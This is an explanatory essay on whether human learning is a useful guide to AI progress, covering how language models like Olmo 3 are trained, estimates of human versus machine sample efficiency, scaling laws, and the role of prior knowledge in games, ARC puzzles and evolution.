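# Human learning as a guide to AI progress, and where human-like learning mechanisms would matter

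## How machines and people learn

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have compared their systems with people since the field began, partly to measure progress and partly to find ideas for improving the systems. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, match or outdo people at many tasks, but their developers train them on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Some researchers think this difference is the best available clue to what AI still lacks. Others think it is a poor guide unless the goal is to rebuild the human mind. Judging between these views requires a rough idea of how machines and people learn.

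### One language model, from raw text to use

A language model is a mathematical function that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, chunks that are usually a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and repeats this step to produce a text (Nathan Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers its predictions depend on.

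Most companies keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI released nearly everything behind its model Olmo 3, including the data, the code and the intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training. The figures here are for the 7-billion-weight model, the smaller of two sizes, in the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Olmo 3 was never among the strongest models, but its developers trained it in much the usual way.

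Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, consumes over 90% of the computing. The Olmo team assembled about 5.9 trillion tokens. Roughly three quarters came from general web pages, 14% from academic documents and 7% from computer code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. At the start the weights are random and the predictions worthless. The training program takes a passage, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and computes a penalty, the loss, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69, a probability of one hundredth costs 4.6, and full confidence in the right token costs nothing. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards through the network, layer by layer, to find how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Gradient descent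 moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × (change in loss per unit change in that weight)

Each training step for this model averaged over a batch of about 4 million tokens, so the whole run took roughly 1.4 million steps. No one labels the verbs or explains what a loop is. Grammar, facts and the conventions of Python end up in the weights to the extent that they help predict the next token.

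Two shorter stages follow, both on selected text. One uses 100 billion tokens, including a good deal of mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The other uses 50 billion and extends the model's maximum input length to about 65,000 tokens. The resulting base model continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks.

Fine-tuning applies the same arithmetic to requests paired with good answers. The Olmo 3 team used 2.27 million such examples, about 670,000 of them programming problems. Commercial laboratories pay human experts for much of this material. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes job listings for people who will turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers who will draft realistic securities filings. He estimates that at least hundreds of experts contribute to each skill. The Olmo 3 team spent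 less by having other language models write most of the answers. For one large set of Python problems, the team kept only the programs that passed tests written by another model.

This kind of imitation has limits. The average score of an intermediate version of the model fell from 70.3 to 64.5 when Ettinger and colleagues continued fine-tuning it on a larger model's answers. They then paired each of those answers with a worse one from a very small model and trained their own model to favour the better answer, which raised the average to 72.9. They made this a separate training stage, called preference tuning, with 200,000 pairs.

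In reinforcement learning, the model has no example answer to copy. It produces its own attempts at a task, called rollouts, and each attempt receives a numerical reward. The final stage of Olmo 3's training used about 105,000 prompts. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and for about 23,000 programming prompts it ran the code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Open-ended chat has no such check, so another language model supplied the score. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a programming problem, and the two that pass receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the passing attempts are 0.75 above average and the failing ones 0.25 below. The update makes the tokens in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable. If all eight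 pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The team therefore removed in advance the problems that the model already solved more than five times in eight.

Dwarkesh Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of generating data by using computing power to find good attempts, then training on them. This leaves out the role of failed attempts, but it shows why the earlier training stages matter, since a model that never produces a correct attempt has nothing to reinforce. The gains for Olmo 3 were uneven. Between the end of preference tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, its score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 75.9 to 88.2, while its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style programming problems, rose from 75.1 to 75.2.

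Some developers reorder these stages or skip one. Apertus 1.5, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), went through reinforcement learning before preference tuning, and a research variant of Olmo 3 skipped fine-tuning.

When training ends, developers normally freeze the weights, so every user gets the same weights and no conversation changes them. The model can still adapt because its predictions depend on the text in its input. If a user pastes in the manual for an invented programming language and a few sample programs, a capable model can often write passable code in that language. This kind of adaptation, called in-context learning, needs no training run. It lasts only as long as the text stays in the input, so the user has to paste the manual again in a new conversation.

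### What a person learns from

Human learning has no such sequence of stages. A newborn's brain already has distinct areas, long-range wiring, reflexes and drives, so nobody starts from random weights. People have long disagreed about how much knowledge comes with that structure. Dwarkesh Patel puts the human genome at about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, and argues that this is too small to hold anything like the trained weights of a large model. He thinks evolution supplied good learning machinery and good goals, and each person learns the content. Other writers think evolution provided more specific head starts.

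People then learn from years of seeing, hearing and handling things. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, though he warns that he has not double-checked the figure and that the method of counting is controversial. He also notes that people blind from birth are as competent as anyone else at tasks that don't depend on sight. If so, the volume of sensory data cannot be the main source of human intelligence.

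Teaching and practice also let people work directly on their latest mistake. A beginner who cannot see why a loop never stops can ask someone, or change one line and run the program again. In pretraining, the next passage does not depend on what the model just got wrong. Reinforcement learning is closer to practice, since the model learns from its own attempts and errors, but developers still pick the problems and write the checks for its answers. People also learn from consequences that no one arranged as a lesson, as when a programmer remembers a bug that took up a colleague's afternoon.

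Much of this account is well established. Rewards and punishments change behaviour, practice improves skill, and learning changes the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons. The rule that governs those synaptic changes is less certain. Any learner with many adjustable parts faces the problem of credit assignment, which *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) illustrates with chess, where a player has to work out which moves led to a win or a loss. In a network, the problem is to work out which connections to adjust. Backpropagation solves this for artificial networks, but how the brain solves it "remains unknown", according to *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, a preprint by the neuroscientist Valerio Francioni and colleagues.

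Few neuroscientists think the brain runs backpropagation in its textbook form. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) reviews the usual objections. Backpropagation adjusts each weight using an error signal that depends on everything downstream, while a synapse has only local information. It sends the error back through connections that mirror the forward ones, and the brain has no obvious way to keep the two sets matched. It also relies on derivatives, but neurons fire in spikes, which have no well-defined derivative.

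The brain might still reach a similar result by other means. Francioni's team gave mice a task through a brain-computer interface, so the experimenters knew how particular neurons contributed to success. They found signs of teaching signals tailored to individual neurons. According to MIT, where the team did the work, neuroscientists had doubted that brains could be this precise. The result narrows the possible explanations, but theorists still disagree about where the cortex would compute an error. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* divides most models into those with dedicated error neurons and those in which the error arises on the dendrites (input branches) of the neurons that represent the content.

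### Three meanings of "comparing AI with people"

A comparison between AI and people can be about performance (how well each does a task today), experience (how much data or practice each needed to get there), or mechanisms (the processes that produced the skill). Writers often switch between these without saying so, and the example of learning to program shows why that causes problems.

Olmo 3 outperforms a student who has just finished a one-semester Python course, at least on self-contained exercises. It solves about 90% of the problems in HumanEvalPlus, which ask for short Python functions, and 75% of those in LiveCodeBench. Few students would get near 75% on LiveCodeBench after one course. The comparison is less clear for a software engineer's whole job. Dwarkesh Patel counts software engineering among the jobs that present problems far from the training data every day, and he would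 bet on more demand for human engineers in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI is a useful complement to them.

On experience the student wins easily. The model's pretraining included 409 billion tokens of code, about two thousand times all the language that Patel estimates a person hears and reads by adulthood. Another 20 billion tokens of code came soon after, and then the fine-tuning examples and the problems with tests. The student also brought a childhood and twelve years of school to the course, and how to count those is a matter of real dispute. But no method of counting puts anything like that much code in front of the student. (A model that picks up an invented language from a pasted manual is a harder case, because the new experience is then small for the machine too.)

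Brain scans provide some evidence about the mechanisms people use to learn programming. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports scans of programmers with an average of 11 years' experience. Reading code engaged a network of frontal and parietal areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that is also used for formal logic, and the pattern of activity there differed between "for" loops and "if" conditionals. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues, 2020) also traces the skill mainly to areas that serve many kinds of demanding thought. Some of the same researchers later scanned undergraduates before and after a first Python course. They concluded that the course "recycles" areas already used for logic, according to the OneNeuro Initiative's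 *Researchers watched students’ brains as they learned to program* (2025).

So the student learned fast partly because much of what the task required was already in place. Fine-tuning a machine similarly builds on what it learned in pretraining. But a scan of this kind shows where activity occurs, not the rule by which synapses changed, so it can't establish whether the student's brain uses anything like gradient descent. The shortness of the course doesn't prove that people have a better learning rule either, because the advantage might come from what the student already knew.

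In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and Nathan Lambert, a core contributor to Olmo 3, disagreed publicly about how to interpret the gap in experience. Patel took it as a sign of what researchers must still solve before AI can match human intelligence. Lambert replied that preoccupation with it leads the field in the wrong direction. The question is whether the way people learn is a good guide to improving AI and, if so, for which parts of the problem.

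## What sample efficiency is and how far ahead people are

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a particular level of performance on a particular task, given what it already knows. To compare two learners, we have to fix the task, the level of performance, the unit for counting data and the starting knowledge. The human advantage is then the amount of data the machine needs divided by the amount the person needs. Popular comparisons often leave one of these four conditions unstated, and changing any of them can change the ratio greatly.

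Learning to program shows how the comparison depends on the task, the level of skill, the unit of experience and the learner's starting knowledge. People can write a working function after one course, but they may never catch up with a small model at guessing the next token of someone else's code. The level of skill matters because returns diminish. In the scaling law set out below, halving the error due to limited data takes nearly seven times as much data, so a ratio measured among beginners need not hold among experts. The unit matters because, as Dwarkesh Patel notes, a student may work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a common method of reinforcement learning has the model attempt each problem hundreds to thousands of times. A thousand problems are therefore a thousand items of experience if we count problems, but hundreds of thousands to millions if we count the model's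 attempts. Starting knowledge matters because a pretrained model may need only the manual to use an invented programming language, while a network with random weights could not read the manual.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence in similar terms in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined it as how efficiently a learner acquires skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it brings to the task), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from anything it has met. He chose efficiency over skill itself because developers can give a system skill by supplying unlimited data or building the answers in. No one is born knowing chess, so we can infer that a person who plays it well has a general ability to learn, but a chess program's skill may come entirely from the intelligence of its programmers.

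In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet thinks that if people only want a system to handle a task as originally specified, its performance on that task is the right measure. Efficiency becomes important only when the system has to cope with situations its makers did not plan for. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet's definition in the form of a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning. It does accept that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence, which is all that the comparison with people requires.

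### Counting words

The most familiar comparison counts language. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads an average of 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, this comes to

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words.

He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is about 50,000 times the human total, and 100 trillion about 500,000 times. A word averages slightly more than one token, so the true ratios are perhaps a quarter lower. The ratio for Olmo 3 is about 28,000.

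Patel's summary, "close to a million fold", is at the high end, since it would require a model trained on about 200 trillion tokens. Another figure in circulation, a factor of 10,000 for a twelve-year-old who has heard about 100 million words, is too low. The open models Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 Scout were trained on about 15 trillion and 40 trillion tokens, or 150,000 to 400,000 times the child's total.

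The estimate for people is fairly secure. Someone who took in 50,000 words a day would reach 330 million by age 18, and some people become fluent on much less than Patel's average. The figure for models depends on how much text developers choose to train on. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, some 1,400 times the number of words a person takes in. The ratio for Olmo 3 is twenty times larger because text was available and adding more of it improved the models, not because language models became twenty times worse at learning.

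Developers also use extra data to save on running costs. A common rule of thumb is that about 20 tokens per weight gives the best predictions for a fixed amount of training computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers go far beyond this to get a small model that is cheap to run. The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on about 840 tokens per weight. A larger model could have reached the same loss with less data, but each answer would have cost more to produce.

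The two learners also end up at different levels. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay on why brains and artificial networks differ, notes that even a weak language model of 2024 had broader knowledge than any individual person. Some of the trillions of training tokens covered dozens of languages, obscure case law and the plots of forgotten films. The word count therefore shows that people become competent adults on a tiny fraction of the language developers feed to models, but not how much less language people need to learn any particular skill.

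### Counting what the eyes take in

Children take in sights, sounds and touch along with words, and some researchers think that leaving these out makes the comparison misleading. In slides for a 2024 lecture at Harvard, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old has already taken in over fifty times as much data as a large language model. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second each and by 16,000 waking hours, then compared the result with 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each.

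LeCun's figure of 10 bytes (80 bits) a second per fibre is too high. Koch and colleagues (2006) measured how much information the output cells of guinea-pig retinas transmit, and from this estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second along roughly a million fibres, or about 10 bits a second per fibre. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so in the corrected column below, the second eye adds only a fifth to the first eye's total. That column also updates the text figure to the 40 trillion tokens used to train Llama 4 Scout.

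| | LeCun's figures | Corrected figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate per fibre | 80 bits a second | 10 bits a second |
| Both eyes together | 160 million bits a second | 12 million bits a second |
| Total by age four | 1,150 terabytes | 86 terabytes |
| Text for one model | 20 terabytes | 80 terabytes |
| Vision divided by text | 57 | about 1 |

At the corrected rate, a twelve-year-old has received about 300 terabytes of data, nearly four times as much as the text, so by this measure people have no advantage in sample efficiency.

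But most of those bits are repetition. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* gives the example of sitting in a room and staring at a computer screen, where almost everything the eye sends is predictable from the moment before. According to the same essay, attempts to measure the useful content of images, video and sound usually give the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Patel estimates that everything a person senses by adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total is 100 billion, that is about 260 tokens per waking second, and the machine's 10 to 100 trillion tokens are 100 to 1,000 times as many. The person can therefore come out ahead by a factor of hundreds or slightly behind, depending on how far one compresses the visual signal.

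These figures put rough numbers on Byrnes's point about people who are blind from birth. If vision supplies over 99% of sensory data, as he estimates, a blind child has received less than 3 terabytes by age twelve, with no general loss of competence. That is about a twenty-seventh of the text in the table and a hundredth of what a sighted child has received. Deafblind people receive even less. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are still fully intelligent. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, however, describes deaf and blind people as much worse at language tasks, though their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, often remains normal.

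One reply is that the senses overlap. A blind child still picks up cups, bumps into tables and hears people come and go, and a child can learn that a cup has an inside as well by touch as by sight. Perhaps a learner needs some direct contact with the physical world, but not much. This is plausible, and a model trained only on text has no such contact. But accepting this reply means abandoning the original argument, because the *amount* of sensory data no longer explains anything and only the kind of experience could.

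The evidence that this kind of experience would help language models is weak so far. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, adding images and other media to the training data has not greatly changed how fast models improve with scale. Leading models now train on many images too, so a comparison that includes vision in the human total should also include it in the machine's. It should also include the skills that vision supports. A four-year-old can walk through a crowded room and find a dropped toy under a chair, whereas Patel notes that millions of hours of robot demonstrations have not been enough for complex, open-ended physical work.

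### What a larger model could save

The brain's size is another possible explanation for the human advantage, because larger models generally learn more from each token, but Patel argues that models 20 times larger would not close much of the gap. That figure comes from comparing the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion weights in a leading model. It assumes that a synapse is equivalent to about one weight, though nobody knows the true ratio. His argument rests on a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts a model's loss from its size and its data.

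The law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. They fitted the final loss L to

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is not fully predictable. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training data. Each shrinks as N or D grows, but ever more slowly. The published exponents were a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

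Now take a trained model and ask how much data it could have saved by being larger. Let r be its size term divided by its data term, so that the two together equal (1 + r) × B/D^b. With unlimited weights the size term vanishes. The larger model can therefore let its data term grow to that whole sum and still have the same loss. If it uses D′ tokens,

B/D′^b = (1 + r) × B/D^b

and rearranging gives

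D/D′ = (1 + r)^(1/b).

This is the most that size alone can save. The amount depends on r, which is simple to calculate for models that split their training computation optimally between size and data. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer can make the model 1% larger and the data 1% smaller without using more computation. The size term then falls by about a% and the data term rises by about b%. At the best split these changes cancel out, so a times the size term equals b times the data term, and r = b/a. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same condition with calculus and finds that the 2022 advice on how to split the budget holds up well.

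With the published exponents, r is 0.82 and the saving is a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. Even an infinitely large model would therefore need about a tenth of the data, while people seem to need a thousandth or less. He concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

The 2022 constants contained errors, but the corrected values still do not support the idea that size is enough. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published formula worse. Their exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, give a saving of about a factor of 7. The fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which uses results from a different collection of web text, gives about the same saving.

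A more serious criticism concerns the form of the law. It treats size and data as independent, so that extra weights help equally however much data the model has seen. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, measured how the loss changes across two large sets of training runs and found that increasing both together helps more than the simple sum allows. They raise the sum of the size and data terms to a power k:

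L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E

On their own runs, this cut the average error in predicting the loss of models beyond the fitted range from 5.2% to 0.7%. But the formula for the saving does not change, because two models with equal loss still have equal sums inside the brackets. The exponents from their fit give savings between 2.6 and 8.6.

The starting point matters much more. Patel's figure of 10 applies to a model with the best split between size and data, and many real models are far from that split. If the size term is three times the data term, the 2022 exponents give a saving of 4^(1/0.28), or about 140. The table gives the saving for three real models, using the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. Chinchilla is the model that Hoffmann's team trained to test their advice.

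| Model | Weights | Training tokens | r | Most that size could save | Tokens still needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.45 | 2.8 times | 110 billion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.1 | 7.4 times | 190 billion |
| Olmo 3 (smaller size) | 7 billion | 5.9 trillion | 4.1 | 85 times | 70 billion |

GPT-3 was already large for its data, so more weights would have saved little text. Olmo 3 is small for its data, so a larger model could have reached the same loss with a small fraction of the text. The figures for both models are only illustrative, because each was trained on different text from the runs used to fit the constants. The last column still supports Patel's main point. Allowing for overtrained models greatly reduces his headline ratio of a million, but even with unlimited weights, each model would need 300 to 900 times the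 words a person meets by age 18.

This reasoning applies the law far beyond the evidence. A brain with 100 trillion synapses and 210 million words has about two millionths of a token per synapse. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fit badly only for five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, and some of those had losses up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar computation. Videau and colleagues also found that the simple law's errors grow where size and data are most out of balance. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that its predictions get worse as the gap in computation between the runs used for fitting and the runs to be predicted widens.

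If those five runs are a guide, enormous models trained on very little data would do worse than the formula predicts, which would strengthen Patel's case. But the formula describes models trained in the usual way. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training extremely large models on small, varied datasets with unusually big weight updates, in the hope that they would generalise as people do. The proposal is untested. If it worked, size would matter when combined with this training method, which could not have been seen from the 2022 curve.

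### People are bad at predicting tokens

Patel compares models with people using the scaling law, which predicts how well a model guesses the next token. The comparison is not straightforward, because people do not learn to guess the next token well from a small amount of reading.

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues asked 60 people to guess each next token in a passage of web text. The players saw the correct token after each guess. They got 29% of 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 got 56% on the same dataset, and a model with only 125 million weights beat every player. Seven people made more than 500 guesses, which took around five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

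Part of the gap may come from the players' inexperience with tokens that are only fragments of words. The gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues kept only whole-word tokens, but this filter also tends to remove rare names, on which the models may have an advantage.

Accuracy also ignores how confident a guess is, while the loss takes it into account. No one can state probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so a second experiment showed 54 people two candidates at a time and asked how likely each was to be the real continuation. The researchers used the answers to estimate the participants' perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a predictor is in effect choosing between. People again did worse than fairly small models such as GPT-2-large. The estimate rests on only 120 passages and assumes that everyone has the same expectations, but the researchers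 judged that the method's known errors were too small to explain the gap.

These results overturned a widely quoted figure. A 2020 presentation had put human perplexity at about 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3, which would have made people much better predictors than the best model of the time. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that the human figure was extrapolated rather than measured. Researchers had related ratings of how human some sentences sounded to the perplexity of a few weak models, then extended that relationship far beyond those models.

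People's poor performance at predicting text weakens Patel's conclusion about a different curve. We can also use the corrected constants to estimate the loss of an infinitely large model trained on a person's 210 million words, if we treat each word as one token. That loss is 1.82 + 1.88 = 3.70, or a perplexity of about 40. The 125-million-weight model that beat every player had a perplexity of about 29 on a similar collection of text. These numbers are rough because the collections differ and the extrapolation is extreme. But they leave open the possibility that people predict text no better than the law predicts for a huge model with their reading history, and no one has shown otherwise.

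After 210 million words, people can hold a conversation, follow an argument and learn a trade. Language models have acquired comparable abilities only after reaching a lower loss than people ever reach. Either people learn these things without needing to predict tokens well, or they predict the few tokens that matter well and the rest badly. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* favours the idea that people are better on the important tokens, but leaves open how they do it. This cannot be settled with a scaling law, because the loss averages over all tokens and the formula contains no measure of skill.

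For the same reason, the formula cannot rule out large gains from size. A reader of Dwarkesh Patel's essay objected that a small change in loss can sharply change performance on real tasks. Beyond some threshold, the reader argued, a model might need far fewer examples to learn something new, either in reinforcement learning or from its input alone. Another reader thought models may already be better than people at learning a language from material in the input. If so, part of the enormous amount of pretraining goes into making the model able to learn quickly afterwards, and the fair measure of a pretrained model would be how much *new* data it needs for a new task.

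## What a learner already knows, and when a comparison is fair

An adult who opens an unfamiliar video game already expects that things fall, that ladders are for climbing and that the game has a goal. A network with random weights starts with none of these expectations, except any that its designers built into its structure. If the adult finishes in a minute and the network needs days of play, the ratio of those times reflects both how fast each learns and how much each had left to learn. A learner who already favors a few explanations needs only enough evidence to choose among them, which is far less than a learner who treats every explanation alike would need to reach the same conclusion.

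People can't put aside their background knowledge when researchers test them. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine learning comparison studies* gives the example of a driver who is watching for pedestrians and can't separate that task from their knowledge of how pedestrians look and behave. But experimenters can change a task so that background knowledge no longer helps.

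### A video game without the usual clues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and reaches a door. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but did not explain the goal. They recruited 120 players online for each version of the game, and nobody played more than one. The layout and the shortest route were the same in every version.

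| What the researchers changed | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different game states visited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Pictures mislead (the monster looks like a coin, the ladder like fire) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
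| Empty space misleads, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects, and decoy blocks surround them | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| No visual clues to objects, their meaning, their use or their similarity | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Turning the game on its side, so that gravity pulled sideways, raised the time to about three minutes. So did reversing the arrow keys.

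Specific knowledge clearly helped. In the original game nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of 120 players reached the key first. More general expectations mattered more. Players lost the most time when they could not tell which spots were worth investigating, or could not assume that things that look alike behave alike. Without any visual clues, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. If the 20-minute average leaves out the people who quit, it understates the difficulty.

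To check whether the altered games were simply harder for any learner to make out, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent with a curiosity reward, which encourages exploration. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for the agents of the time. Hiding what objects were, where they were or what they could be used for made no significant difference to the agent's performance, but removing visual similarity nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. The researchers attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which processes a pattern in the same way wherever it appears on the screen. This design gave the agent a helpful assumption before training, so it wasn't an entirely blank learner.

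These results show that prior knowledge accounts for much of people's speed, but a large gap between people and the agent remains. In a pilot with a simple game, people needed about 3,000 key inputs, and 6,500 after the researchers replaced the familiar pictures. The agent needed about 4 million in both versions, which is about 1,300 times as many as people needed with the familiar pictures and about 600 times as many without them. At the same rate of pressing keys, 20 minutes in the hardest version of the main game would take roughly 60,000 inputs, still far fewer than the agent needed for the easier pilot game.

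Some of the remainder may be due to what people still knew, since even in that version things fell downwards and the left key moved the character left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled to finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. This is anecdotal evidence from the game's own designers, not a measurement.

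In an online discussion with Byrnes, one participant inferred from results like these that the human learning algorithm is similar to ordinary ones. Others pointed to programs that learn some Atari-style games about as fast as people do once programmers build in concepts of objects, physics and goals. The input counts do not support a conclusion as strong as the first participant's, although the 2018 agent is not representative of current agents, which learn from far less play.

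Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. Dubey's team made a simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space. The 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Puzzles that look abstract

Prior knowledge also affects tests that seem to require little of it. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to measure learning efficiency, which he equates with intelligence. Each puzzle shows two to four pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Many of the rules involve reflection, symmetry or falling, which people know from everyday experience.

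Most researchers had fed these grids to models as text. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treated them as pictures. Their network had only 18 million weights, and they trained it solely on 400 ARC puzzles and extra examples generated for each, about 400,000 pairs in all. For each new puzzle, they briefly trained the network further on that puzzle's few examples and on flipped, rotated and recoloured copies of them.

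The network solved about 27% of the new puzzles without assumptions suited to images. It solved 54.5% once the researchers built in the assumptions that a grid has two dimensions, that neighbouring cells belong together, and that a pattern stays the same when it moves or grows. A combination of this network and a second one reached 60.4%, compared with a reported human average of 60.2%. DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion weights, had scored 15.8%.

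It is hard to say how much data the small network needed. It saw two to four original examples of each new puzzle, but had already trained on 400,000 pairs from other puzzles. Without that earlier training, it still solved 26.4% of the puzzles using only the new puzzle's examples and the built-in assumptions. Those assumptions came from decades of computer vision research, which a count of training examples leaves out. Even with them, the combined system solved only 11.1% of the puzzles in ARC-2, a harder successor.

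### Evolution as pretraining

People bring a good deal to any task, and some of it may be older than they are. A common objection to comparing human and machine data holds that evolution is our pretraining. The argument has four steps:

1. A fair count includes all the experience that shaped a learner before the task.
2. Natural selection shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years.
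3. This gave newborns the kind of knowledge that pretraining gives a model.
4. A person's own lifetime therefore leaves out most of the relevant data.

The third step is the weakest, and Patel's objection that the genome is too small is stronger than his figure of 3 gigabytes suggests. That figure matches one byte for each of about 3 billion base pairs, but each pair is one of four possibilities and takes only two bits to record, which brings the total down to 750 megabytes. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a web essay critical of the AI industry, compares the genome with the roughly 12 gigabytes needed to hold a small language model of 8 billion weights. The genome must also describe the rest of the body, and any knowledge of language it contains has to suit every language, since a child can grow up speaking any of them.

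This rules out inheriting anything like a large model's weights, but not inheriting useful knowledge, which can be compact. At two bytes per weight, the whole ARC network of Hu and colleagues would fill 36 megabytes, a twentieth of the genome, and the assumptions that doubled its score would take up far less. Studies of infants are consistent with some knowledge being inherited. In the research that Dubey and colleagues review, infants treat objects as connected, bounded wholes by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months. The expectations that mattered most in the video game are therefore among the first to appear, but this is weak evidence that they are innate, because a two-month-old has already spent hundreds of hours looking around.

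The size of the genome also doesn't measure how much trial and error went into it, since a short genome can result from a very long search. But if the first step of the argument is about the total amount of search, the total for machines has to include the decades in which researchers tried network designs and training methods and kept the few that worked.

Patel himself holds a more plausible version of the argument, that genes specify the brain's learning machinery and rewards rather than its knowledge. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, who defends neural networks against unfair comparisons, argues similarly in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021) that the genome can probably specify only general wiring principles, and that artificial networks already share some of them.

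But this version of the argument no longer explains away the human advantage, which is usually why people bring up evolution. If evolution supplied better machinery for learning, that machinery is what researchers might hope to find by studying people. The essay that Byrnes was answering in the online discussion similarly says that an appeal to evolution "just relocates the question". Someone still has to work out what the genes encode and how it speeds up learning.

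### What a trained model still needs to learn a new skill

Patel's second reply does not depend on the genome. If trillions of tokens of pretraining only bring a model to the level of a newborn, or even an educated adult, each further skill should then take little training. Yet he argues that a pretrained model needs a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while an educated person does not. This comparison is better than one of total word counts because both learners start with a great deal of knowledge.

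The strongest evidence against Patel's argument is in-context learning. A leading model can often pick up a new notation from a single example, or use an unfamiliar software library correctly after reading its documentation once, which is about as much new material as a person would need. The number of experts that companies hire is also a poor measure of the minimum needed, because companies buy as much data as is worthwhile to make a commercial product reliable. Still, using a library correctly for an afternoon falls well short of professional skill, and the adaptation is temporary. Patel's argument is therefore most convincing for deep, lasting skills and weak for simple ones that a model can pick up from a manual.

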